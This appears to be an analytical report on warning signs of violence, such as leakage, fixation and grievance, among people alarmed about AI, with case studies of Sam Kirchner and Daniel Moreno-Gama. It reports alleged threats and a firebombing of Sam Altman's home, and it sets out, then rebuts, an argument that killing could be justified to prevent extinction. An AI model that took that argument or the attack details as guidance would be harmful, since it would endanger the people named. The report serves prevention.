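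The samples also have different inclusion criteria. In *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence*, Clemmow, Gill and colleagues (2020) combined records on 115 mass murderers and 68 lone-actor terrorists. The mass murderers had to have killed at least four people, whereas the terrorists needed only to have planned an attack. People who talk about their plans are more likely to be caught before they attack, so a sample that includes failed plots will contain more of them. When Clemmow and colleagues divided all 183 people into high-leakage and low-leakage groups, both groups contained terrorists and mass murderers. *Leaking in terrorist attacks*, a review of the international research, concludes that terrorists apparently leak more often than other mass murderers, but some of that difference probably comes from the inclusion criteria.

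The recorded rate of leakage also depends on how thoroughly an attack is investigated. Lankford and colleagues found leakage in 87% of the deadliest attacks but in 52% of the cases in the FBI study, excluding attacks that appeared in both. In Peterson and colleagues' data, attackers who leaked killed an average of 8.5 people, and those who did not killed 6.1. More dangerous people may talk more, but reporters and official inquiries also investigate very deadly attacks much more thoroughly, and they find remarks that would go undiscovered in a smaller case.

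Younger attackers leak much more often than older ones. In Peterson and colleagues' sample, 18 of the 21 shooters aged 20 or under had leaked, compared with 61 of the 149 older shooters. Rates from school shootings therefore overstate how often adult attackers leak, and investigators found no leakage by about half of the adults in the FBI study. Andrew Kehoe, who killed 45 people, most of them children, when he bombed a school in Michigan in 1927, apparently told no one, and he had an explanation ready for the explosions his neighbours had heard on his farm.

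### Different listeners hear different things

Rose and Morrison separated three kinds of content: support for violence, intent to commit it, and specifics of a plan. People expressed support mostly in writing, online and to the public. They tended to speak about intent and specifics, with people they took for fellow sympathisers. When they did share intent or specifics online, they mostly used private messaging apps. None of them stated on Twitter that they intended to attack.

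If the same holds in groups worried about AI, the moderators of a public forum would see someone praising an attack, but that person would send the plan by direct message to a member they expected to approve. Since that member may not be a moderator, guidance on handling worrying messages would have to reach ordinary members too.

These results call for some caution. Of the 31 people, 19 belonged to groups of two or three, and telling a partner about the plan is part of planning. Rose and Morrison answer that most of those who confided in sympathisers had also leaked to other people. Undercover FBI agents or informants were also in contact with 22 of the 26 leakers, and some of these agents and informants asked questions that drew out more than the leakers would have said if left alone.

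Only two of the 26 leakers started an attack, compared with three of the five people who had kept quiet. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that leakage gives the authorities a chance to step in. The comparison rests on only five people who kept quiet, and the sample included only people who had been convicted, so it left out attackers who died.

### A cry for help or a search for fame

Telling people about a planned attack makes it more likely to fail, and researchers disagree about why so many attackers do it. One explanation is that leakage is a cry for help from a suicidal person who has lost hope. The other is that it is a bid for attention from someone who wants to be famous. Peterson and colleagues argue that punishment may suit an attention seeker, but that criminal charges could make things worse for someone in a mental health crisis.

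They tested both explanations on their 170 shooters. Of the 49 who had been in counseling, 36 had leaked, roughly twice the rate among the rest. Of the 53 who had been suicidal before the attack, 35 had leaked, compared with 15 of the 47 who showed no sign of being suicidal. After adjustment for age, location and other factors, the odds of leaking were seven times as high for shooters with past counseling and 3.7 times as high for those who had been suicidal. Shooters driven partly by psychosis were less likely to leak.

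Shooters who had studied past massacres or staged their attack as a performance also leaked more often in the raw counts. None of these links held up once the researchers adjusted for the other factors, and they report no association between fame seeking and leakage. Their results table lists an odds ratio of 11.9 for a fame-seeking motive, but this is almost certainly a copying error, because the figure and its margin of error are identical to those in the row for young shooters.

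The data therefore favour the cry for help, though less strongly than they first appear to. Only 12 of the shooters had a fame-seeking motive, too few to rule out a real effect of fame-seeking. The estimate for counseling is very imprecise, with a plausible range from two to 25. Peterson and colleagues used public records and treated missing information on mental health as a "no", so a shooter who received little coverage would tend to be recorded as having had no counseling and having told nobody. That alone could produce some of the link between counseling and leakage. Even a solid link would show only that troubled people talk more, not that they talk in order to get help.

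In Meloy and O'Toole's experience, leakage generally does not come from a wish to be caught or stopped, because such a wish would imply a conscience that many of these attackers lacked. They suggest that attackers leak out of excitement, a feeling of power, a desire to frighten people, or anxiety they cannot keep to themselves. Lankford and colleagues think that suicidal attackers may want somebody to stop them, consciously or not. Neither side has direct evidence of motive. The disagreement matters less to a moderator, because a person who talks about killing himself and others needs urgent attention either way.

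Silver, Horgan and Gill looked for other predictors and found only one. Mass murderers were more likely to leak if they had a grievance against a particular person or organisation. A grievance against a category of people, an idea or a movement made no significant difference. By that result, a man furious with one AI company would be more likely to talk than a man who hated technology in general. But terrorists, who usually act for an idea, also leak at high rates, so the silence of a person whose anger is abstract is not reassuring.

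### What bystanders noticed and did

The FBI researchers looked for documented signs that a shooter's behavior had made somebody more than minimally uneasy before the attack. In all 63 cases at least one person had noticed such behavior, and on average people from three different parts of the shooter's life had. Partners had noticed in 13 of the 15 cases where the shooter had one, and schoolmates in 11 of the 12 where he was a student. Family members had noticed in 68% of all cases, friends in 51% and people who knew the shooter online in 10%. The attacks date from 2013 or earlier, so the online share would probably be higher today.

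In 83% of the cases someone raised the matter with the shooter, and in 54% someone who had noticed did nothing. The figures overlap because several people had usually noticed, and they reacted differently. In 51% of cases somebody told an authority other than the police, such as a school or an employer. In 41% somebody told the police, but no bystander told them about leakage.

The sample helps to explain that last finding. The study includes only attacks that took place, so a leak that led the police to stop one would not appear. The behaviors on the FBI's list also ranged from threats to poor sleep and changes in weight. Silver, Simons and Craun acknowledge that many of them would not have suggested deadly violence to a reasonable person, so not everyone who did nothing was ignoring an obvious danger.

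Disrupted plots provide better evidence about leaks that led to intervention. In *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), U.S. Secret Service researchers examined 67 plots against American schools that were disrupted between 2006 and 2018. The plotters' friends, classmates and other peers were the ones who most often saw or heard them communicate about the plot, and many plots were discovered because students reported them. In many cases, though, other students had noticed something and kept it to themselves. This study has the opposite bias to the FBI's because it includes only plots that were discovered, and it cannot show how many of the plotters would have attacked.

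Reporting does not always prevent an attack. Lankford and colleagues found that police had received a report of worrying behavior before 80% of the deadliest shootings, and of a specific interest in killing before 47%. The larger figure overstates how often the public raised the alarm, because it includes any earlier contact with the police. The Charleston church gunman counts as reported because officers had arrested him over drugs and trespassing. The smaller figure is more worrying, because those attacks happened even though police had been told of an interest in killing. Before the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, neighbors, relatives and others had warned the FBI or local police about the gunman. In the Finnish case, officers interviewed the student about his online videos the day before he attacked. They found that he had broken no law and let him keep his gun.

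### Why people stay silent

The most common reason leakage goes unreported seems to be that listeners do not believe what they hear. Meloy and O'Toole call the untrained listener the weak link, and say he manages his own anxiety by rationalising, deciding that it was a joke, or denying that he heard it. Trained listeners can also fail to report. Five months before Charles Whitman shot people from a tower at the University of Texas in 1966, he told a university psychiatrist that he had fantasised about doing so. The psychiatrist reported nothing, and explained afterwards that other students often made similar references to violence.

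Others take the remark seriously but feel bound to the person who made it. The FBI researchers mention loyalty, disbelief and fear of the consequences. The mother of the man who attacked a college in Oregon in 2015 said she had thought about calling the police but didn't want her son to go to jail. Lankford and colleagues cite research on averted school attacks in which students were more willing to report an acquaintance than a close friend. They add that people often assume public appeals to report suspicious behavior are about strangers. They compare reporting a threat with suicide prevention, where relatives sometimes call the police to check on someone because they see the call as protecting him.

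A third obstacle is the assumption that somebody else will act. Psychologists have shown since the 1960s that people are less likely to help when other witnesses are present and passive, and Meloy and O'Toole suspect that the same happens when several people know of a threat. This could easily happen in a chat channel where each of 500 members can see that the moderators are online. Rose and Morrison point to later research in which the effect weakened when the situation looked dangerous, so members who understand what a leak can mean may be less inclined to wait for others to act.

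People also hold back because they know only part of what is happening. Meloy and O'Toole noticed in their cases that relatives might see the preparations at home while colleagues or classmates heard the talk. Anyone who knew about both would have been alarmed. Some people also do not trust the authorities to handle a report well. Lankford and colleagues expect people to report more often if they believe the police will treat both them and the person they are worried about decently. Members of a campaign group may also stay silent for fear that a report would become a news story about their movement, though nobody appears to have studied this.

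### People who leak and never attack

The table shows how many attackers had leaked. A moderator who sees a worrying message needs to know how many people who write such messages go on to attack, which studies of attackers can't show. Meloy and O'Toole conceded in 2011 that research on leakage had no comparison groups and that nobody had examined the people who leak and then do nothing. The FBI researchers likewise warn readers not to treat the behaviors they list as predictive. Whitman's psychiatrist badly misjudged him, but was probably right that nearly all the other students who talked that way were harmless.

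Later researchers compared attackers with others who had caused alarm. In the school and terrorism studies described earlier, leakage did not clearly distinguish the two groups. It did so only in the survey of people who had made threats, which is less relevant to attacks for a cause.

The null results probably arose because many of the non-attackers, as with direct threats, had come to notice through something they said, so leakage was common in both groups. Leakage could be far more common among attackers than in the general population and still not distinguish two groups chosen this way. An assessor who already has a file on someone therefore learns little from the fact that the person talked. The assessor may learn more from what the person said, particularly if it included a target or a date, though Meloy and O'Toole could only suggest in 2011 that such details affect how well leakage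 predicts an attack. They advise against judging a single remark in isolation and recommend looking at once for further leaks and signs of planning.

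## Telling alarm about AI from fixation and grievance

In most settings, someone who says that everyone will soon be dead worries the people around him. In a group that campaigns against advanced AI, he may only be repeating what the others think, so the belief is useless as a warning sign of violence. *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails*, an opinion article in RealClearMarkets, recounts that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told an audience in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly". Abrams describes a documentary trailer in which a speaker mentions knowing people who work on AI risk and don't expect their children to reach high school.

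Talk of deadlines is also a poor way to tell alarm from fixation. According to City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, Stop AI has held regular protests since April 2024 under the slogan "Stop AI or We're All Going to Die", and its website gave its aim as preventing human extinction within one to three years. Kirchner said on a podcast that he and other members did not care about their criminal records because "we're all going to be dead soon". Stop AI, which had used similar language itself, later alerted the police to his alleged intentions.

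### When concern becomes fixation

Researchers on fixation look at how a belief affects the person who holds it. In *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* (2025), Kristinsdottir, Freestone and colleagues quote a 2011 description of fixation as a warning behavior by Meloy and his colleagues. The person returns to his subject more and more, his opinions grow more strident, and he speaks of its object with anger and contempt. His family or associates feel the effects, and his work or social life usually gets worse. Kristinsdottir and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how a person holds a belief as well as what he believes.

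Strong preoccupation is normal. Kristinsdottir, Ebner and Whitehouse (2025), in *Extreme overvalued beliefs and identities*, give the examples of people absorbed in their children, a spouse or a sports team. They cite an assessment of 377 targeted attacks, which estimated that fixation came before 81%. Because the assessment covered only attacks, it does not show how many fixated people attack.

The decline in work and social life is the most useful part of the description, but it is harder to judge among people who fear AI. Some leave university or a well-paid job to work on the problem full time, which can look like collapse to a parent. A better guide is whether the change brings the person into contact with colleagues and practical tasks or cuts him off from them. A woman who gives up a doctorate to run a campaign still has to answer emails and attend meetings. Someone who has stopped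 sleeping, lost his job and quarrelled with his friends over AI is in trouble, whether or not he is dangerous.

Anger at named people needs similar care, because a handful of executives make the main decisions in AI and it is hard to criticise those decisions without naming them. The criticism becomes worrying when its focus shifts from an executive's decisions to the executive's family, movements or death.

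### Extreme overvalued beliefs

Psychiatrists have tried to define the kind of belief that drives this sort of fixation in people who are not psychotic. They started with the case of Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. One team of psychiatrists thought he had delusions caused by schizophrenia, and a second found him legally responsible. The court rejected an insanity defence because other right-wing extremists in Norway shared his beliefs. *Anders Breivik* (Rahman, Resnick and Harry, 2016) proposed the term "extreme overvalued belief" for beliefs like his, adapting the "overvalued idea" of the late nineteenth-century German psychiatrist Carl Wernicke.

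Some forensic psychiatrists define an extreme overvalued belief as one that others in the person's culture or subculture share. The person relishes, amplifies and defends the belief, which grows more dominant and more resistant to challenge over time. They have an intense emotional commitment to it and may use violence to serve it. A delusion is a fixed false belief that the person's group does not share, and it often comes with other signs of psychosis, such as hearing voices. An obsession is an unwanted thought that distresses the person and that they try to resist.

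Rahman (2018), in *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs*, sketches how an ordinary shared belief might grow into an extreme one. The person sees more and more extreme material and nothing that contradicts it, and eventually links the belief with harm to himself or others. Wernicke thought that contrary evidence normally keeps a strong idea in check, and that the trouble begins when it no longer reaches the person. This suggests that one warning sign is a member of an AI group who used to enjoy arguing about the risk but now treats every objection as treachery, even if his estimate of the risk is the same as before. Other members are well placed to notice this, since these groups spend much of their time arguing about probabilities and timelines.

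In a later paper also titled *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs*, Rahman, Hartz and colleagues (2020) tested whether psychiatrists could apply the definition. They showed 109 forensic psychiatrists 12 invented criminal cases, four for each type of belief, and asked whether the motive in each was an obsession, a delusion or an extreme overvalued belief. Agreement on the four cases of extreme overvalued belief was 0.91 on kappa, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

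The test was easy, and Rahman and colleagues admit that they planted obvious clues. Pierre (2020), in *Forensic Psychiatry versus the Varieties of Delusion-Like Belief*, points out that the delusional characters also heard voices or spoke incoherently, so the psychiatrists could sort the cases without using the definitions. In older studies, agreement on delusions averaged only 0.69. Rahman and colleagues also did not let the psychiatrists answer that a belief was normal, which is the answer a moderator in an AI group would need most often.

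Pierre also objects that "extreme" describes the crime and not the belief, so the term cannot explain why one believer attacks and another does not. Rahman and colleagues concede this too. The objection is especially strong for AI, because a peaceful safety researcher may share her belief with a subculture, refine it for years, defend it with passion and organise her life around it. She then meets every part of the definition except violence, which under the definition only "may" follow. The concept may help a court classify a man who has already attacked, but it cannot help a moderator identify him beforehand.

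The distinction from delusion is more useful, though the internet has blurred it. Pierre describes people who believe that unknown enemies are following them and controlling their minds. Psychiatrists would normally call this a paranoid delusion, but such people now find and reassure one another online, even when they live thousands of miles apart. He also doubts that Breivik's beliefs were all shared, because nobody else thought Breivik was the future regent of Norway. A delusional belief can be recognized by its personal element. Pierre observes that it is easy to find people who believe that God speaks to human beings, but much harder to find anyone who agrees that a particular man is the Messiah. Likewise, many people believe that AI could end humanity, but a man who believes that an AI system has chosen him to prevent it will probably be alone in that belief, and he needs a clinician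 whatever his risk of violence.

### Radical opinion and radical action

Terrorism researchers have spent longer studying why most believers never act. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) answer that opinion and action are separate, and picture them as two pyramids. At the bottom of the opinion pyramid are people who don't care about a cause. Above them are those who sympathise with it, then those who think it justifies violence, and at the top those who feel a personal moral duty to commit violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law, to terrorists who attack civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and a high place in one does not imply a high place in the other, so somebody who defends assassination in an online argument may never have attended a protest.

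The evidence on how often people with radical ideas turn to violence comes mainly from jihadist terrorism. McCauley and Moskalenko report that at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain told pollsters that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. They estimate that this was about 50,000 adults in each country, compared with perhaps hundreds who took part in jihadist violence, and conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act. This figure is rough, and nobody has made a similar estimate for people who fear AI. But most people who think about suicide or killing don't act on those thoughts either. McCauley and Moskalenko cite a study in which about 45% of college students reported suicidal thoughts and 5% had ever attempted suicide, and another in which as many as 91% reported having thought about killing someone.

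Some people also take part in political violence for revenge, status, excitement or love, without holding radical ideas. This further weakens the idea of a "conveyor belt" from belief to attack.

People who attack alone are the hardest case for the model, because no group draws them into action and it can look as though an idea alone moved them. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest two types. The first, which they illustrate with Kaczynski, is isolated, aggrieved and often depressed, and resembles the school attackers and assassins described earlier. The second is socially connected and even idealistic, and feels other people's suffering so strongly that he thinks he must act. Clayton Waagner, an anti-abortion extremist who twice shut down clinics across the United States with anthrax threats, turned to action after holding his stillborn granddaughter and thinking of aborted children.

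Waagner's type is rare, but someone who attacked an AI company to save humanity might well belong to it. Such a person might have friends, a job and no obvious decline, so a moderator who waited for signs of isolation would miss him. A sudden emotional shock, followed by talk of a personal duty, might be the only visible change.

The two pyramids also suggest what to discuss with a worrying member. *The ABC Model* (McCauley, 2020) suggests that giving up on changing radical opinions may make it easier to turn people away from radical action. Moskalenko and McCauley (2023) warn that trying to deradicalise followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, would probably do more harm than good. Someone who fears extinction may listen to a friend who shares the fear and rejects violence, but is unlikely to listen to one who begins by telling him that the fear is silly.

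### Mental illness

*Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour* (Sarma, Carthy and Cox, 2022) is the broadest review of the evidence on terrorism and mental illness, which commentators often blame after an attack. It gathered 73 samples covering 13,648 people involved in terrorism. In the 18 samples that reported diagnosed disorders, 17.4% of people had been diagnosed at some point in their lives (plausible range 11% to 26%), compared with the review's benchmark of 29% for the general population.

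This doesn't show that terrorists are mentally healthier than other people. Most of the studies relied on press and court records, which may leave out an illness that nobody thought relevant, and the reviewers rated every study at high risk of bias. In the nine studies that compared terrorists with other people, the terrorists' odds of mental health difficulties ranged from about two-thirds to about three times those of the comparison group. The comparison groups differed too much for the reviewers to combine the results.

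People who attack alone may differ from members of terrorist groups in how often they are mentally ill. Corner and Gill (2015) compared 119 lone-actor terrorists with 119 group members and found signs of mental illness in about 32% of the lone actors and 3% of the group members. The lone actors' rate is close to the 29% of ordinary people who have a mental disorder at some time in their lives. The group members' rate is unusually low, perhaps because groups turn away recruits who seem unstable or because reporters write less about each member of a group. Sarma and colleagues also cite a study of European lone actors in which 37% showed some indication of mental illness and 25% had a diagnosis.

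Even the higher of those figures would help an assessor very little. If 37% of lone attackers and 29% of everyone else have a history of mental disorder, learning that a forum member has such a history makes him only about 1.3 times as likely to be a future attacker, and the chance was tiny to begin with. In a forum of 1,000 members, about 290 would have such a history. A diagnosis also doesn't help predict when someone might attack, because he may have had it for twenty years, whereas the warning behaviors are recent changes.

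Specific symptoms can indicate risk better than the general category of mental illness. Rahman and colleagues note that delusions of persecution are an important risk factor for violence among people with serious mental illness. A man who believes that a named researcher is poisoning him has a target and a reason to act. Hopelessness and suicidal talk also deserve a quick response, since many of the attackers described in earlier sections were suicidal. A group that treated a diagnosis as a warning sign would give its members a reason to hide their illnesses, and could lose the chance to help.

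### Ordinary alarm and signs that deserve attention

The examples in this table are invented. An entry in the middle column is a reason to talk to the person and find out more, but it does not show that he is planning an attack.

| Ordinary alarm | What deserves attention | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I think we have about five years left." | "I'm giving them until March, and after that it's on me." | He has moved from a forecast to a personal deadline for some act. |
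| A member leaves her job to campaign full time and makes friends in the group. | A member loses his job, stops seeing friends and spends his nights reading about one executive. | The preoccupation is narrowing and damaging his life. |
| "That company's chief executive is gambling with our lives." | "He isn't a human being any more. I think about him all day." | The anger has settled on a person and strips him of humanity. |
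| A member argues that violence might be justified in some extreme case. | The same member says he has settled the question and that someone like him has to do it. | A view about ethics has become a personal duty. |
| "I can see why people are frightened enough to do something stupid." | "The man who did it is the only one of us with any courage." | Admiration for an attacker can come before imitation. |
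| "AI systems may be deceiving the people who build them." | "The model has been sending me messages about what I must do." | The belief is about him alone and may be a delusion. |
| A member cries at a meeting about her children's future. | A member gives away his belongings and thanks everyone for their friendship. | He may be planning suicide, an attack or both. |

Any of these remarks can have an innocent explanation. In the fourth row, for example, "someone like him" could mean a lawyer who intends to sue. A friend can ask what he means.

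### Does sincere belief justify violence?

Critics sometimes tell people who fear extinction from AI that if they really believed it, they would be bombing AI companies. The critics usually mean that these people are insincere or that their belief is absurd. The danger is that a frightened person might accept the reasoning. In its simplest form, the argument is that AI will kill everyone, that killing a few people could prevent this, and that killing a few to save everyone is right.

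An attack would not prevent the catastrophe the attacker fears. Companies replace executives, several companies are building similar systems, and governments would respond with tighter security and less public scrutiny. An attack would also discredit campaigners and make the international agreements they want harder to reach. By this reasoning, people who fear extinction have the strongest reason to oppose violence.

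The reply that violence would not help seems sound, but it depends on a prediction. A person who comes to think that a particular attack would work, or that nothing is left to lose, can reject it. A moral reply does not have this weakness, because someone can be certain of the danger and still believe that murder is a wrong way to avert it. Certainty is also uncommon, and someone who kills over a 25% chance of disaster has a 75% chance of being wrong about what was coming. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, has called for governments to enforce a ban, by force if necessary. His proposal concerns what states may do under an agreed law, not private attacks.

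The claim that peaceful people must be insincere is also mistaken. Many Americans sincerely believe that abortion kills children, and hardly any of them have attacked a clinic. The two pyramids describe the same pattern in other movements. But a few people, such as Waagner, do act on their convictions violently, so a group is safer if its members reject violence on moral grounds as well as tactical ones. A member who has only ever said that violence would be bad publicity could drop that objection if he decided publicity no longer mattered.

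### Does apocalyptic talk cause violence?

Abrams argues that apocalyptic talk about AI contributes to violence. She says people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and feel released from ordinary moral rules. She points out that the Islamic State used a vision of the last days to justify its brutality, and that white supremacist "accelerationists" attack infrastructure to hasten the collapse of a system they think is doomed. She wants AI leaders to stay open about the risks but describe them soberly. Weiss-Blatt puts more of the blame on campaigners. In a statement to Fortune that RealClearMarkets quotes, she asked how long "the people fueling AI panic" expected to avoid responsibility for where radicalization leads. City Journal argues that Stop AI gave Kirchner's fixation a moral rationale. At one Stop AI protest, a person dressed as a robot with OpenAI's logo pretended to shoot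 a handcuffed man in the head.

Pause AI and others answer that organised peaceful groups prevent isolation. They argue that people will hear about the danger anyway, and that a frightened person is safer among others who offer him lawful things to do and may notice if he changes. Some campaigners add that environmentalists have used urgent language for decades, and that the extremists among them have mostly committed arson and sabotage and have very rarely attacked people.

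No study appears to have tested either claim on people worried about AI. The nearest experimental evidence for Abrams comes from research on reminders of death, which McCauley and Moskalenko summarise. Making Iranian students think about dying increased their support for martyrdom attacks on the United States, and the same treatment increased American conservatives' support for extreme military force. Talk of extinction also reminds people of death, so it might have a similar effect. But the experiments measured opinion, and a small rise in approval for violence does not show that an attack is likely.

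Kristinsdottir, Ebner and Whitehouse report that four features distinguished the manifestos of violent extremists from the writings of non-violent ones: a threat to the group's existence, demonised opponents, approval of violence, and "identity fusion", a feeling that oneself and the group are the same. Anyone who fears human extinction already sees a threat to their group's existence. If these results hold for AI, the other three features would do more to distinguish a dangerous group from a harmless one. Leaders have some control over at least two of them, since they can refuse to call opponents monsters and can make rejection of violence a condition of taking part. On this evidence, Kirchner's call for OpenAI's executives to be charged with "attempted murder of eight billion people" is harder to defend than saying that AI could kill everyone.

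The evidence for the protective effect is equally weak. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a study that compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals and found that the radicals were more likely to have taken part in political protest. Protest may have given them an outlet, or people inclined to violence may have had no patience for it. Other research they review found that movements tend to turn violent when peaceful activism fails or the authorities suppress it. Groups can also make their members more extreme, for instance by cutting themselves off from outsiders or competing with rivals to seem more committed.

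Kirchner's case supports both sides. Helping to found Stop AI, a nonviolent group, did not prevent whatever happened to him, but the people around him noticed and told the police. City Journal, which is hostile to Stop AI, credits the group for this.

Asking campaigners to speak less about extinction would not stop the message from circulating, because much of it comes from AI companies. According to RealClearMarkets, the manifesto attributed to Moreno-Gama quotes Amodei's description of future AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase from an essay about AI's benefits.

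## Two cases compared with the warning signs: Sam Kirchner and Daniel Moreno-Gama

Kirchner's colleagues saw most of the warning signs within a few days and told the police. In Moreno-Gama's case, moderators, podcast reporters, his parents and a psychiatrist each saw some of the signs over about four months, but nobody seems to have known about all of them. Much of what follows is allegation. Kirchner has been missing since November 2025, so nobody has heard his side, and Moreno-Gama denies the charges.

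### Kirchner before the lockdown

Kirchner was 27 when he disappeared. He had trained in engineering and had worked as an electrical technician and a food delivery driver. After moving to San Francisco from Seattle, he lived in a homeless shelter for four months. Weiss-Blatt collected these details and much of what Kirchner had said in public in the Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*.

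Early in 2024 Kirchner organised protests under the name No AGI. Pause AI's American organisation held one lawful protest with him that February, but refused to let him and Guido Reichstadter chain themselves to OpenAI's doors. The two men then founded Stop AI, and that autumn they blocked the company's entrance and the road outside it.

Kirchner's statements were public at the time. He told a podcast in October 2024 that he was willing to die for the cause. WIRED later reported that in a Stop AI press release that year, he said he would find "life not worth living" if AI took over scientific discovery and people's jobs. An assessor might have noted the hopelessness in that remark, but people who practise civil disobedience often say they will make great personal sacrifices. Reichstadter, for example, went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic's office in 2025.

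By November 2025 Kirchner was also under pressure from a prosecution over the blockades. He had a court hearing on the morning of 21 November, and Stop AI had invited reporters to hear him and two other defendants speak on the courthouse steps beforehand.

### The week of 21 November 2025

Earlier that week, Kirchner argued with other members about the message of an upcoming protest. He then allegedly beat Matthew Hall, the group's leader, who had refused to give him access to its funds. One of the last things he told Hall was that the "nonviolence ship has sailed for me", according to Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed*, which summarises reporting by The Atlantic. Hall afterwards feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies.

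Stop AI said in a public statement that it kept Kirchner away from the money, told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers, and expelled him. Members met him later on the day of the alleged assault, when he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. They were still in touch with him on the evening of Thursday 20 November, and at that point they did not think he was an immediate threat, or that he had a weapon or the means to get one. The group gave no date for its call to the police, so it is unclear whether officers knew of its concerns before he disappeared.

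On Friday morning, Stop AI members found his home unlocked and empty. Remmelt Ellen, another Stop AI activist, wrote that Kirchner had left his phone and laptop behind. Kirchner missed his court hearing, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Some hours before the alarm at OpenAI, he had posted on social media that he no longer belonged to Stop AI.

Just before 11 a.m. the police received an emergency call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices. The company told employees to stay inside and circulated three photographs of the man. It also told them to take off their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. A senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of an active threat. Stop AI warned security staff at the other large AI companies, and the next day it publicly named Kirchner.

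Accounts of what Kirchner had threatened are more definite the further they come from the people who knew him. Stop AI wrote that Hall feared Kirchner might get a weapon, and that it knew of no specific threat. On an archived police radio recording, an officer or dispatcher alleged that he might already have bought weapons. The Atlantic reported that callers had told the police he specifically threatened to arm himself and kill people at OpenAI. The callers may have known things that Stop AI left out, or people repeating a colleague's fear may have begun to state it as fact. WIRED wrote that OpenAI had "purportedly" received a threat, but the internal message it quoted mentioned only information that he had "expressed interest" in harming employees. No published evidence shows that he threatened the company himself.

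In early December police were still looking for Kirchner and warned that he could be armed and dangerous. But Stop AI members told The Atlantic that he was probably lying low, hurt and embarrassed, and that they feared more for his health than for the public. Nobody in the group has seen him since, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). At the press conference covered in that article, Wynd Kaufmyn, one of his codefendants, begged him on the livestream to get in touch. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported in August that Kaufmyn had later gone to jail for locking OpenAI's doors. None of these reports links Kirchner to an attack, and he may be dead, in hiding or living quietly.

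### Moreno-Gama before April 2026

Moreno-Gama lived in Spring, Texas, near Houston, worked part-time at a pizzeria and took classes at a community college. About two years before the attack, he joined Pause AI's public server on Discord, a chat platform. He posted 34 messages there, according to Pause AI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). The group says that none contained an explicit call to violence, but moderators thought one was ambiguous and gave him a warning. It also says that he held no role in the group, took part in no campaigns and attended no events.

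Fortune (2026) linked him to a post on that server from 3 December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Pause AI did not say in its statement which message prompted the warning, so it is unclear whether it was this one.

He also joined Stop AI's Discord server under the name Butlerian Jihad, after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Gadget Review's *Altman Attack Suspect Allegedly Talked About "Luigi'ing" Tech CEOs Online*, a weak source, dates the question to December. If that is right, he asked it within about six weeks of the OpenAI lockdown, while police were still looking for Stop AI's cofounder.

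Reporters for *The Last Invention*, a podcast about AI, noticed the question. One of them privately messaged him to ask for an explanation, and he answered that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs". The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in 2024. The team asked him for an interview and was surprised when he agreed. The host, Andy Mills, spoke to him remotely in late January 2026. After the attack, Mills described the conversation for Longview Investigations, which produces the podcast.

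Moreno-Gama, then 19, told Mills that he had got into politics before his teens through YouTube, first watching the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro and then supporting Bernie Sanders. Later he found videos by Yudkowsky and other prominent people who warn about AI, and it worried him that their opponents seldom had good answers. He believed that AI more capable than humans would probably end the human race. He thought that if more people knew what he knew, they would band together to stop it.

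He became uncomfortable when Mills asked how far people should go. Mills asked whether humanity had to prevent its extinction by any means necessary, and he paused for a long time before saying, "I'll say no comment." Mills then asked whether someone should kill Altman. He paused again and said no, explaining that one person would not make "that much of a dent". He said he did not agree with what Mangione did, but found it interesting that many people "were able to excuse it". Finally, Mills asked whether many others wanted to see violence against the people building AI. He replied that some might feel that way but "not too many people would do it".

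Mills thought him "an earnest, cogent 19-year-old". In his account, Mills does not mention alerting the police, OpenAI or either campaign group before the attack.

His family were worried about his mental health. After the attack, his parents said that he had never harmed anyone, that these problems had begun recently, and that they had been trying to "get him effective treatment", according to AM 590 The Answer's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home*. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, told a court that he had sought help for problems that included psychosis, and that he began seeing a psychiatrist in February 2026, within weeks of the interview. Neither she nor his parents have said whether anyone treating him, or anyone at home, knew that he had talked about attacking executives.

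### The attack and the court cases

Prosecutors say that Moreno-Gama spent weeks arranging a car and a weapon, then drove from Texas to California to kill Altman. According to records described in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026), he checked into a San Francisco hotel on 6 April, spent the night of 8 April in Redding, in the north of the state, and returned the next day. A young woman had phoned the hotel to ask for a late checkout for him. In June the police were trying to identify her because they suspected that he had help.

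Prosecutors allege that Moreno-Gama threw a firebomb at Altman's home early on 10 April, setting a gate on fire. Within an hour he was at OpenAI's headquarters, trying to break in and saying that he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt.

Officers found a document on him that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026). He had emailed a version to his former college the same day. Prosecutors say that in the document he admitted trying to kill Altman and asked others to join him.

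Pause AI banned him when it heard the news. A moderator began deleting his messages, the group's usual practice after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised investigators might need them. Discord also banned him, for "off-platform behavior", according to a profile in Fortune (2026).

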